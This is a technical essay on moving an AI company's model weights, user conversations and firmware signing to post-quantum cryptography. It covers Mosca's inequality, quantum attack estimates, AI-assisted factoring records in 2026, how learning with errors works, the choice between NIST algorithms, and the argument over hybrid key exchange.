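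If the second key is an RSA public key, the file contains an AES-encrypted model next to an RSA-encrypted key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the same arrangement for a design that must stay confidential for ten years, where anyone who saves the file today and later obtains the RSA private key can open it. The company can quickly rewrap the AES key in its own copies, since an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes, but it can't do so in a copy that a thief already has.

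A transfer can expose weights that are safe in storage. Suppose one data centre decrypts the weights and sends them to another through an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker who records the traffic can read the weights once they can break the connection's key establishment. The recording would fit on a cheap disk, since a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte. It is much less useful to the attacker if the company sends the file still encrypted under an AES key that both sites already hold, provided they didn't exchange that key over the same kind of connection.

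The accelerators in the table are the chips that run the model. Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which hardware hides data even from the people who operate the machine. When a server starts, its chip signs a statement of what software the server is running. A key server checks the signature and releases the key that decrypts the model's weights. An attacker who could forge the statement would receive that key, so even a chain of symmetric keys may depend on one elliptic-curve signature.

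The security of agents' access keys also depends on the encryption of the connections that carry them. A long random key has no mathematical structure for Shor's algorithm to exploit, but an attacker who records the connection could recover the key by later breaking the encryption. If keys expire within hours, a key recovered this way would no longer work.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is late. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years migration takes and $z$ the years until somebody can break the encryption. There is a problem if

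$$x + y > z.$$

The company sends its last message under the old algorithm in year $y$, and that message must stay secret until year $x + y$. If the algorithm is broken before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret. The company therefore has to finish migrating by year $z - x$, where $z$ is the year of the break.

CISA's strategy uses a rougher test to choose which systems agencies report first. A system meets it if data recorded now would still be sensitive if decrypted in 2035. The test compares $x$ with $z$ but leaves out $y$, so it can miss data that a slow migration would expose.

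Two break dates, 2029 and 2035, show how much depends on $z$. Tom's Hardware's *Go maintainer joins collective klaxon about encryption breaking quantum computers* reports that Valsorda, who used to plan for 2035, now argues that the work must be finished by 2029. Counting from the end of 2026 to the end of each year, $z$ is 3 or 9. The company might need 2 years to migrate if it controls both ends of a connection and 7 if it has to wait for suppliers. Suppose weights must stay secret for 3 years, after which newer models have overtaken them, and conversations for 20.

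| What needs protection | 2 years to migrate, break in 2029 | 2 years to migrate, break in 2035 | 7 years to migrate, break in 2029 | 7 years to migrate, break in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in transit, secret for 3 years | 2 years late | 4 years to spare | 7 years late | 1 year late |
| User conversations, secret for 20 years | 19 years late | 13 years late | 24 years late | 18 years late |
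| Firmware signatures, replaceable key | 1 year to spare | 7 years to spare | 4 years late | 2 years to spare |
| Firmware signatures, key fixed in a chip that serves 6 years | 5 years late | 1 year to spare | 10 years late | 4 years late |

For model weights, the deadline for replacing the encryption depends on both guesses. If the encryption is broken in 2035, the company has until the end of 2032, but if it is broken in 2029, the deadline is now.

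Conversations fail in every column, and would even if the company migrated instantly. A conversation from 2016 would still be within its 20-year confidentiality period if the encryption were broken in 2035. The company should still migrate quickly, because finishing a year sooner protects another year's worth of conversations.

### Why signatures follow a different rule

"Harvest now, decrypt later" works only against encryption, because a recorded signature contains no secret to decrypt. A forged signature does harm only if a machine accepts it, so the company is safe if every machine stops accepting the old algorithm before it is broken. With no period of secrecy to add, the test becomes $y > z$. The table's third row uses this rule.

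Hardware complicates it. Many chips check firmware against a public key, or a fingerprint of one, that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon. The company can't update such a chip to trust a new algorithm and has to retire it instead. If a chip serves for $L$ years and the company keeps buying the old kind until year $y$, the last one leaves service in year $y + L$. There is a problem if

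$$y + L > z.$$

This looks like Mosca's inequality, with the equipment's service life in place of the time data must stay secret. It explains why the fourth row is so much worse than the third, and why a purchasing decision this year can matter more than a software project.

Even keys that the company can replace need replacing before the old signature algorithm is broken. The update that makes a machine accept a new algorithm is signed with the old one, so after the break an attacker could forge such an update, and the machine couldn't distinguish it from the real one. Old signatures that serve as evidence, for instance on contracts or audit logs, also need a new signature or timestamp before the break, because afterwards nobody could tell them from forgeries.

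### How large a quantum computer the attack needs

Estimates of $z$ start from the size of machine the attack needs. For RSA-2048 on superconducting hardware with the standard error-correction method, the latest figure comes from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026). Its circuit does arithmetic with thousands of small primes instead of one enormous number. Each prime has its own table, but all the tables use the same address, so the circuit can fetch values for several primes at once.

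Compared with the settings that the Google researcher Craig Gidney published in 2025, their smaller design roughly halves the number of costly operations, from 5.88 billion to 2.99 billion. The running time falls only from 3.1 days to 2.7. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) gets the operations below a billion with a circuit compiler that uses language models, so AI now helps to lower these estimates too. (A Toffoli is one of the costly operations.)

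Other error-correction methods and hardware have reduced the number of qubits needed even further. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that pack more protected information into the same number of qubits, and gives several combinations of size and speed.

| Estimate | Hardware | RSA-2048 | 256-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Lau | Superconducting, standard codes | Under 1 million qubits in 2.7 days, or 3.2 million in 16 hours | Not estimated |
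| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* | Superconducting, standard codes | Not estimated | Under 500,000 qubits in minutes |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Denser codes | Under 100,000 qubits in a month, or 400,000 in a day | Not estimated |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | Single atoms | About 102,000 qubits in 97 days | About 26,000 qubits in 10 days |
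| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | About 23,000 qubits in 3.1 days, or 611,000 in 1.25 hours | Under 30,000 qubits in an hour |

Elliptic curves take less time to break than RSA-2048 on every type of quantum computer for which the table gives both times. Google's design needs at most 90 million resource-intensive operations to break the curve, about a thirtieth of Sharma and Lau's count for RSA. A company that moved from RSA to elliptic curves for their shorter keys made its connections easier for a quantum computer to break.

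How quickly a quantum computer can break a key determines which uses are at risk first. Modern web connections establish a new key each time, so an attacker has to repeat the calculation for every recorded session. At 10 days per key, an atom-based quantum computer could open about 36 sessions a year. Its owner would use it on transfers of model weights or on a firmware-signing key that thousands of machines trust, rather than on an ordinary user's chat. A quantum computer that needs an hour per key could open nearly 9,000 sessions a year, and one that needs minutes might forge a login while the real one was still valid.

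The largest error-protected computations on atom-based systems so far have used about 500 qubits. Physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but have not computed on them. Everyone who produced the atomic estimate has a position at Oratomic, a start-up that works on such machines. The falling estimates are evidence that a smaller machine would suffice, but they are much weaker evidence about when one will exist.

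### The September 2026 factoring records

Ordinary computers are also getting better at factoring. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used GPUs and AI agents to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Lu's record lasted 16 days, until Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors.

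Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job ran at low priority on as many as 2,048 otherwise idle chips. It took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so it used about 1,100 chips on average (technews, 2026, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*). The software uses the general number field sieve, a decades-old method that Claude didn't make fundamentally faster.

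Current RSA keys are still far harder to break than the 896-bit record. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ times as much work, which agrees with the standard formula for the sieve's running time. The record took 30 GPU-years, so RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a hundred thousand years on ten million GPUs.

For 1,024-bit keys the same formula gives a factor of only about 30, or some 900 GPU-years. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month, if the memory-intensive steps scale as well as the rest. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents have since found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys at this length, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Any 1,024-bit key in the inventory needs replacing now, regardless of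 progress in quantum computing.

### The case that the quantum threat is overstated

On the forum Hacker News, the commenter newpavlov asks whether quantum computers have factored 21 yet. The commenter would ignore most warnings until a quantum computer can factor any 32-bit number, and would expect at least another decade to pass after that. The doubt has a basis, because laboratories have long promised useful quantum computers and the published estimates assume millions or billions of consecutive operations with hardly an error.

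Another commenter replies that once a quantum computer can factor 32-bit numbers, 256 bits could be months away, because most of the difficulty lies in building error-corrected qubits at all. A machine that can factor 32-bit numbers with full error correction already has nearly all the necessary parts. Going to 256 bits takes about eight times as many error-corrected qubits and, in the simplest version of the algorithm, about 500 times as many operations. That is a lot of engineering, but the difficulty of factoring on ordinary computers grows far more steeply. The largest number factored by a quantum computer may therefore stay tiny until shortly before these machines become dangerous.

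"Months" is also a guess, because nobody has scaled up such a machine. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a better early warning, which is solving a 512-bit Diffie–Hellman problem with a short secret exponent. This uses every component of the attack on RSA-2048 but needs only about 6,700 cat qubits for 21 minutes. Even so, the qubits would have to go two months without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. A company could list success on this test in its risk register as an event that triggers a review.

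The disagreement over timing matters least for conversations. Suppose a quantum computer factors 32-bit numbers in 2030 and a break follows in 2040, after the further decade the sceptic expects. The weights and firmware signatures would then be safe, even if migrating the weights took 7 years, but conversations from 2026 would still be exposed for six years. Waiting is justified only if someone can be confident that no break will come for more than 20 years. Qubit counts are not enough to justify that confidence, because a mathematical advance like the one behind December's disclosures needs no quantum computer.

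### An order of replacement

The company can start replacing cryptography before its inventory is complete. CISA and the G7's cybersecurity group recommend identifying critical data first, then listing the cryptography and mapping what depends on it (Vance, 2026, *CISA, G7 Urge Organizations to Begin Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*). The company's most valuable data are the model weights and the conversations, and it already knows which connections carry them.

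Key establishment on those connections comes next after the 1,024-bit keys, because an attacker may already be recording the traffic. The link between the data centres is the easier of the two to change, since the company controls both ends, and a recording of it would be more useful to an attacker than a recording of any single conversation. RSA-wrapped keys belong in the same group if outside backup services or partners hold copies of the files.

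Hardware purchases come next. Because the company can't change the key in a chip it already owns, it should require a post-quantum or replaceable key in its next order, even if it doubts that today's keys will be broken soon. A chip ordered in 2028 may still be running in 2034.

The company can then replace its model-file signatures, signed tokens and server certificates, starting with whichever requires updating the most machines. AES-256 doesn't need replacing, but the company should still record where it uses AES so that it can act quickly if somebody finds a weakness in it.

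## Choosing replacement algorithms

Once the company knows what to replace first, it can choose from three post-quantum standards that NIST has published: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures. NIST is working on more. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on a problem called learning with errors. Anyone choosing an algorithm should understand this problem, because a solution to it would break both.

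### Learning with errors

A computer can easily solve a thousand linear equations with a thousand unknowns, but the task becomes very hard if every equation contains a small error, called noise. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), which defines ML-KEM, traces this problem to work by Regev in 2005. The attacker sees random noisy equations and has to recover the secret values.

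All the arithmetic is modulo a number $q$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with $q = 41$, the number 40 is one step from 0.

Suppose the company's server picks the secret $s_1 = 7$, $s_2 = 12$ and makes four equations modulo 41, adding a small error to each:

| Left-hand side | Exact value | Error | Published value |
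|---|---|---|---|
| $3s_1 + 10s_2$ | 18 | +1 | 19 |
| $15s_1 + 4s_2$ | 30 | −1 | 29 |
| $22s_1 + 9s_2$ | 16 | +2 | 18 |
| $8s_1 + 31s_2$ | 18 | −1 | 17 |

The first and last columns are the public key. The server keeps the rest to itself.

An attacker might treat the first two equations as exact and solve them by elimination. Multiplying the first by 5 gives $15s_1 + 50s_2 = 95$, or $15s_1 + 9s_2 = 13$ modulo 41. Subtracting the second leaves $5s_2 = -16$, or 25 modulo 41, so $s_2 = 5$ and $s_1 = 17$. These values fit both equations but are far from the secret, even though each equation was off by only 1.

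With numbers this small, the attacker can try all 1,681 pairs and keep those that nearly fit every equation. In ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, the secret is 768 numbers between −2 and 2, and the number of combinations has 537 digits.

Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a bit. The sender adds up a random selection of the equations, say the first and third, which gives

$$25s_1 + 19s_2 \approx 37.$$

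To send a 0, the sender transmits the numbers 25, 19 and 37. To send a 1, the sender first adds 20, about half of 41, to the last number. The sum is 57, which is 16 modulo 41, so the sender transmits 25, 19 and 16.

The server knows the secret, so it can work out the left-hand side exactly: $25 \times 7 + 19 \times 12 = 403$, which leaves 34. It subtracts 34 from the last number it received. The bit is 0 if the result is within 10 of zero, going either way round the circle, and 1 otherwise.

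- For the first message, $37 - 34 = 3$, so the bit is 0.
- For the second, $16 - 34 = -18$, which is 23 modulo 41, so the bit is 1.

The 3 in the first result is the sum of the errors in the two equations, +1 and +2. Larger errors would break decryption. With errors of +5 and +6, the published values would have been 23 and 22, which add up to 4 modulo 41. A sender who wanted to send a 0 would transmit 25, 19 and 4. The server would get $4 - 34 = -30$, which is 11 modulo 41, and read a 1. In this example, decryption works as long as the total error is between -9 and +9.

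The designers therefore need enough noise to defeat ordinary algebra but not so much that decryption fails. ML-KEM uses $q = 3329$. Its decryption noise is a sum of about 1,500 products of small numbers, plus some rounding, and must stay below roughly a quarter of $q$, or 832. NIST puts the chance that an ML-KEM-768 exchange fails at $2^{-164.8}$, so in practice users will not see a failure.

The one-bit scheme is also vulnerable to an attacker who can send altered messages and observe how the server reads them, a weakness ML-KEM has to repair. Starting from 25, 19 and 37, the attacker raises the last number step by step. The reading flips from 0 to 1 when the attacker has added 8, because $3 + 8 = 11$. The attacker now knows that the error was 3 and that $25s_1 + 19s_2$ is exactly 34. Two exact equations of this kind reveal the secret.

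ML-KEM prevents this by having the recipient repeat the sender's encryption. The sender encrypts 256 random bits and derives all the other random choices from them, so the recipient can re-encrypt the decrypted bits and compare the result with the ciphertext received. If the two differ, the recipient continues with a random-looking key without signalling an error.

### What the module structure saves and what it risks

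Without further tricks, a key the size of ML-KEM-768 would need 768 equations in 768 unknowns. That is 589,824 coefficients of 12 bits each, or about 885 kilobytes. ML-KEM instead divides the coefficients into nine blocks, three by three, and generates each block from a single column. A block with four columns would look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -d & -c & -b \\ b & a & -d & -c \\ c & b & a & -d \\ d & c & b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

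Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the number that drops off the end moved to the front and its sign changed. Real blocks have 256 rows and 256 columns, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries. Mathematicians call the resulting object a module, which is where the "M" in both names comes from.

Both sides can generate these numbers from a 32-byte seed. The public key contains this seed and the 768 published values, which take up another 1,152 bytes, for a total of 1,184.

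FrodoKEM, a scheme without structure, also replaces the coefficients with a seed, but its public key at a similar security level is still 15,632 bytes, about 13 times as large as ML-KEM's. In ML-KEM, a column of 256 numbers behaves like a single number in the calculation, so one ciphertext carries 256 bits. FrodoKEM needs several sets of published values to carry as many bits.

The security of the smaller keys depends on the assumption that attackers cannot exploit the repeating pattern. The equations correspond to a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The pattern makes this a structured lattice. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. A quantum algorithm that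 Anthropic published in November 2026 does exploit it, but requires far too many computing resources to threaten the standards. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and the planned FN-DSA all depend on the same assumption, so an organisation that uses only these has no fallback if it proves false.

### Options for key establishment

ML-KEM is the only one of NIST's new key-establishment algorithms with a finished standard, published in August 2024. With this key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), one party sends a public key, the other uses it to encrypt a random value, and both derive the same 32-byte secret from that value. Ryan writes that most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

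CRYPTREC (2026), a Japanese evaluation from March, found that ML-KEM runs faster than traditional schemes and has adequate margins against known attacks, but that its larger keys may not suit devices with little memory. NIST will formally re-evaluate the ML-KEM standard every five years, or sooner if somebody finds a mathematical weakness.

HQC is the intended backup. It relies on error-correcting codes, which repair messages damaged in transmission. The sender deliberately adds so many errors that only the owner of the secret key can remove them. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 and expected to finish the standard in 2027. In June 2026, its page *PQC Standardization Process* still listed HQC only as selected, so a company can plan for it but should not yet build products around it. HQC is a hedge against a break in lattice-based encryption, but less clearly against every attack that exploits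 repeating patterns, because it also uses such a pattern to shrink its keys.

The table shows how many bytes each side sends. Algorithms in NIST's security categories 1, 3 and 5 should be at least as hard to break as AES with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys, respectively. The HQC figures come from the designers' submission and may change.

| Algorithm | Public key | Reply | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
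| X25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 32 | 64 | None: a quantum computer breaks it |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | 1,568 | 1 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 2,272 | 3 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 3,136 | 5 |
| HQC, middle size | about 4,500 | about 9,000 | about 13,500 | 3 |

### Options for signatures

Perlner (2024), in *FIPS 204 Status Update*, expected ML-DSA to become the main NIST-approved signature for general use. Its public key is a set of noisy equations $t = As + e$, where $A$ holds the coefficients, $s$ is the secret and $e$ is the noise. To sign a file, the owner picks random small numbers $y$, computes $Ay$ and hashes a rounded version of it together with the file. (A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the input.) The hash determines a challenge $c$, and the signer answers with

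$$z = y + cs.$$

Anyone can check the signature by computing $Az - ct$, which is very close to $Ay$, and confirming that it leads to the same challenge.

If the signer published every answer, the secret would slightly bias them, and an attacker who collected enough could work out the secret. The signer therefore discards any answer outside a fixed range and starts again with a new $y$. For ML-DSA-65, NIST gives the expected number of attempts as 5.1.

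SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. In the simplest signature of this kind, the signer makes two secret numbers for each bit of a message and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes. A forger would need to reverse the hash function to find the other numbers.

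Such a key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature reveals more of its secrets. SLH-DSA uses trees of hashes to connect a huge number of small keys under one public key of at most 64 bytes. An SLH-DSA key pair can sign $2^{64}$ messages. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* notes that this would take more than 58 years at ten billion signatures a second.

SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to generate. Each security level comes in an "s" version with smaller signatures and an "f" version with faster signing. Signing with the smallest version requires 2.2 million hash calculations, which Dang, of NIST, says takes about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary server processor.

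Many uses need far fewer than $2^{64}$ signatures. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, April 2026) proposes six variants for signing software, firmware and certificates, whose signatures are smaller and faster to check. Each key could sign at most $2^{24}$ times, or about 16.8 million. The comment period ended in June, but the draft can still change.

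FN-DSA, based on the Falcon design, has the smallest signatures of the lattice schemes. It is also harder to program safely, because signing requires random numbers from a precise bell-shaped distribution, which the reference program produces with floating-point arithmetic. Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry* warns that programmers have to take care that running time and memory access don't reveal the key. NIST plans to publish FN-DSA as FIPS 206, but had not released a public draft when the software company wolfSSL described its own version in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*, around September 2026.

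| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 64 | None: a quantum computer breaks it |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 5 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 48 | 16,224 | 3 |
| SLH-DSA-192f | 48 | 35,664 | 3 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 5 |
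| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | 5 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 1 |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 | 5 |

(Sizes are in bytes, and those for FN-DSA come from the Falcon submission. Category 2 means at least as hard as finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash.)

NIST is also looking for signatures based on other mathematics. Its May 2026 announcement, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, lists FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV as still under consideration. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) sorts them into four mathematical families, and only HAWK's uses lattices.

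MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV are based on systems of quadratic equations with many unknowns. SQIsign uses maps between elliptic curves and has very small signatures, according to flyingpenguin's *NIST Announces Third Round Post Quantum Signatures*. In FAEST, MQOM and SDitH, the signer proves they know a secret by simulating a calculation shared among several parties. A company has no reason to use any of the nine candidates in a product yet. NIST dropped five others in the same round and may drop more.

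### How a hybrid combines two secrets

A hybrid scheme runs an old and a new algorithm side by side, so an attacker has to break both. The most common one for web connections combines X25519, a form of Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve, with ML-KEM-768. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, an internet standard by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (August 2026), sets out the details.

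The browser sends its ML-KEM public key and its X25519 value, which take $1{,}184 + 32 = 1{,}216$ bytes. The server replies with an ML-KEM ciphertext and its own X25519 value, which take $1{,}088 + 32 = 1{,}120$ bytes. The exchange totals 2,336 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519 alone and 2,272 for ML-KEM-768 alone.

Both sides now hold two secrets of 32 bytes each. They write one after the other and pass the resulting 64 bytes through a key-derivation function called HKDF, which uses hashing to turn its inputs into keys. In simplified form,

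$$K = \text{HKDF}(K_{\text{ML-KEM}} \,\|\, K_{\text{X25519}},\ \text{transcript}),$$

where $\|$ means joining end to end and the transcript is the record of the messages exchanged so far. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out $K_{\text{X25519}}$ but would still be missing 32 bytes of the input, and guessing them means trying up to $2^{256}$ values. The same holds the other way round if somebody breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer while X25519 is still intact.

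The order of the two secrets matters only for certification. NIST's rules require the first secret to come from an approved method, so a product that uses this hybrid needs a certified ML-KEM implementation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues define another hybrid in which the secret from the elliptic curve P-256 comes first, so only the P-256 implementation needs to be certified. They also warn that the security analysis depends on the TLS transcript, so a developer who copies the joining step into another protocol can't assume that the result is safe.

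### The dispute over hybrids

Governments disagree about whether to keep the old algorithm in a hybrid with the new one. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms for US national security systems, includes ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 and does not require a hybrid. According to PQShield's *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 and the Role of Quantum Safe Algorithms*, the agency did its own analysis and considers the listed algorithms suitable for long-term use. In an agency presentation in March 2026, Stern did not expect major revisions to the list during the transition, but the presentation came before the November lattice results.

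The main argument for using ML-KEM alone is simplicity. Every additional algorithm means more code to write, test and certify, and coding mistakes cause failures more often than weaknesses in the mathematics do. Organisations that adopt a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 may also have to migrate a second time to remove X25519, which adds no protection once large quantum computers exist.

The German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, give more weight to the risk that the new algorithms fail. BSI's technical guideline TR-02102 recommends using post-quantum key establishment together with a traditional method. ANSSI gives similar advice in its position papers of 2022 and 2023, and expects post-quantum algorithms to be used alone from about 2030. Both agencies already allow hash-based signatures to be used alone, because hash functions have a much longer track record.

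New algorithms call for caution because even a candidate that has passed several rounds of review can fail. SIKE, a key-establishment algorithm, had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process when researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but in a hybrid with X25519, so the attack did not expose those connections.

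The argument has been most heated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for TLS. One IETF draft specifies how to use ML-KEM without an elliptic curve. Bernstein (2026), who designed the curve behind X25519, objected to the decision to adopt the draft in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*. IETF records show that when the working group's chairs first asked whether to publish the draft, the largest group wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group opposed publication. The chairs therefore found no consensus. They declared consensus in April 2026, which led to another complaint.

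Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, says a hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing, and calls ML-KEM alone worse by every measure. The hybrid does add 32 bytes in each direction. Dukhovni, replying on the same mailing list, points out that publication would only give people who choose ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it, and that the IETF would not mark that choice as recommended.

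The IETF draft on using ML-KEM alone in TLS 1.3 reached its final round of comments on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 13 August. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) explains that publication would help buyers whose rules require a standalone option, while the official registry would still recommend the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 for everyone else.

The hybrid's supporters have the better argument for web connections. Browsers and servers already contain well-tested X25519 code and will need it for years to connect to older systems, so keeping it adds little complexity. It also protects users if somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM, or in a particular implementation of it, before quantum computers arrive. The simplicity argument is stronger for a small device that could otherwise leave out elliptic curves completely.

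X25519 does not protect against a quantum attack on lattices, since a machine able to run one could also break X25519. To protect against such an attack, the lattice scheme must be combined with another post-quantum scheme, such as HQC. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which brings together outside cryptographers, encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

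### Choosing a security level

NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default because it combines a large security margin with reasonable performance. It also advises using the strongest possible parameter set when first protecting data, to reduce the chance of an expensive change later. A company can follow both recommendations by treating ML-KEM-768 as the starting point and choosing a stronger set wherever its systems can support one. CIRG advised on 30 November that adopters choose the highest level each application can support.

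The main reason to choose ML-KEM-1024 from the start is the risk of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which an attacker records encrypted traffic to decrypt in the future. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 later would not protect traffic already recorded. There is more freedom in choosing a signature algorithm if the key can be replaced. Customers' rules may also determine the choice, since CNSA 2.0 includes only the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

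A higher security level protects against gradual improvements in attacks, such as one that makes breaking the encryption a million times easier. It offers less assurance against a new idea that exploits the module structure, because the larger versions of ML-KEM have more blocks but keep the same block size of 256. It does not protect against programming errors.

Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 384 bytes to the public key and 480 to the reply, a total of 864 bytes per connection. The number of blocks rises from 9 to 16, so processing them takes about 1.8 times as long. On a server, these operations take a small fraction of a millisecond, and few users would notice even a doubling. A smart card or a cheap sensor may not have enough memory for the larger version.

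Moving from ML-DSA-65 to ML-DSA-87 adds 640 bytes to the public key and 1,318 to each signature. The public matrix grows from 30 polynomials to 56, but the expected number of signing attempts falls from 5.1 to 3.85. Multiplying polynomials by attempts gives 153 for ML-DSA-65 and about 216 for ML-DSA-87, so signing should take at most about 40% longer. Verifying a signature involves no repeated attempts, so it could take almost twice as long.

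SLH-DSA is the expensive case, because going from 128s to 256s makes each signature nearly four times as large.

### A choice for each use

**User connections** should use the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, because the company doesn't control its users' browsers and they are most likely to support this combination. Conversations may need to stay secret for 20 years, which is a reason to offer a stronger hybrid as well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues define one that combines ML-KEM-1024 with the elliptic curve P-384. Each side sends 1,665 bytes, for a total of 3,330, which is 994 more than the first hybrid requires. The company can use the stronger hybrid whenever the other side supports it, for instance with business customers who run their own software.

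The certificates and signed tokens used with these connections require a separate choice of signature algorithm. ML-DSA-65 is a sensible default because both sides have to send and check many signatures quickly, and SLH-DSA signatures would be too large.

**Long-lived secrets** justify the strongest option available. On the link between its two data centres, the company can require the hybrid with ML-KEM-1024 from the start. It should also keep model weights encrypted during transfer, under an AES-256 key that both sites hold. Staff can carry this key between the sites on a hardware device.

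For stored files, an AES-256 wrapping key is enough unless an outside partner needs to open the file. In that case, the company can wrap the file's key with a hybrid scheme that includes ML-KEM-1024. The scheme should be an established design for file encryption, because the TLS method depends on a handshake transcript, which a stored file doesn't have.

**Model-file signatures** are a good use for SLH-DSA-256s, whose security doesn't depend on lattice problems. Its 29,792-byte signature is negligible next to a terabyte of weights. A delay of a second or so doesn't matter because the company might sign only a few releases a week, and servers check the signature only when they load the model. The company would sign a short list with the SHA-512 hash of each model file, which avoids running the signing algorithm over the whole terabyte. If its tools support only ML-DSA, ML-DSA-87 is a reasonable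 substitute, provided that the company can replace the key later.

**Firmware** needs the most caution where the company can't change a chip's verification key. Hash-based signatures are the natural choice here too. CNSA 2.0 lists two older ones, LMS and XMSS, and allows only their single-tree versions. Their signatures are smaller than SLH-DSA's, but the signer must keep an exact record of which one-time keys it has used. If a signing server fails and staff restore it from last week's backup, it may use some keys twice, and an attacker could combine two signatures from the same key into a forgery. A company that can't rule this out should choose SLH-DSA, which needs no such record.

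SLH-DSA is not part of CNSA 2.0, so a supplier to US national security systems has to use LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87. The NSA has confirmed that ML-DSA-87 is acceptable for signing firmware, but it expected products that support ML-DSA-87 to take longer to appear and possibly miss the agency's hardware deadlines.

The smaller SLH-DSA variants proposed in April would suit firmware well. At 100 signatures a day, a key limited to 16.8 million signatures would last about 460 years. A chip maker should still wait for the final version before building the algorithm into its chips, or use one of the published SLH-DSA versions if it has to order the chips sooner.

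## Moving a running AI system to post-quantum cryptography

The company with two data centres now has to install the algorithms it has chosen while customers keep using the model. It can do this without an outage because the two ends of a connection agree on an algorithm each time they connect. The company adds the new algorithms, watches which connections use them, and switches off the old ones later.

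### The order of work

1. Update the cryptographic software and move every connection to TLS 1.3. The IETF has stopped adding features to TLS 1.2 and defines hybrids only for TLS 1.3, as Ristic (2026), in *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*, explains. An older connection therefore can't use ML-KEM.
2. Turn on hybrid key establishment for user connections and the link between the data centres. An attacker may already be recording this traffic.
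3. Protect the transfers and backups of model weights that take other routes. Recording threatens them too, but they are harder to find.
4. Replace signatures and certificates. A forgery is possible only once somebody can break the old algorithm, so these can follow.
5. Replace hardware roots of trust, the keys built into chips from which all other checks on a machine start. This finishes last because it takes a full purchasing cycle, but the company has to change its purchasing rules at the beginning.

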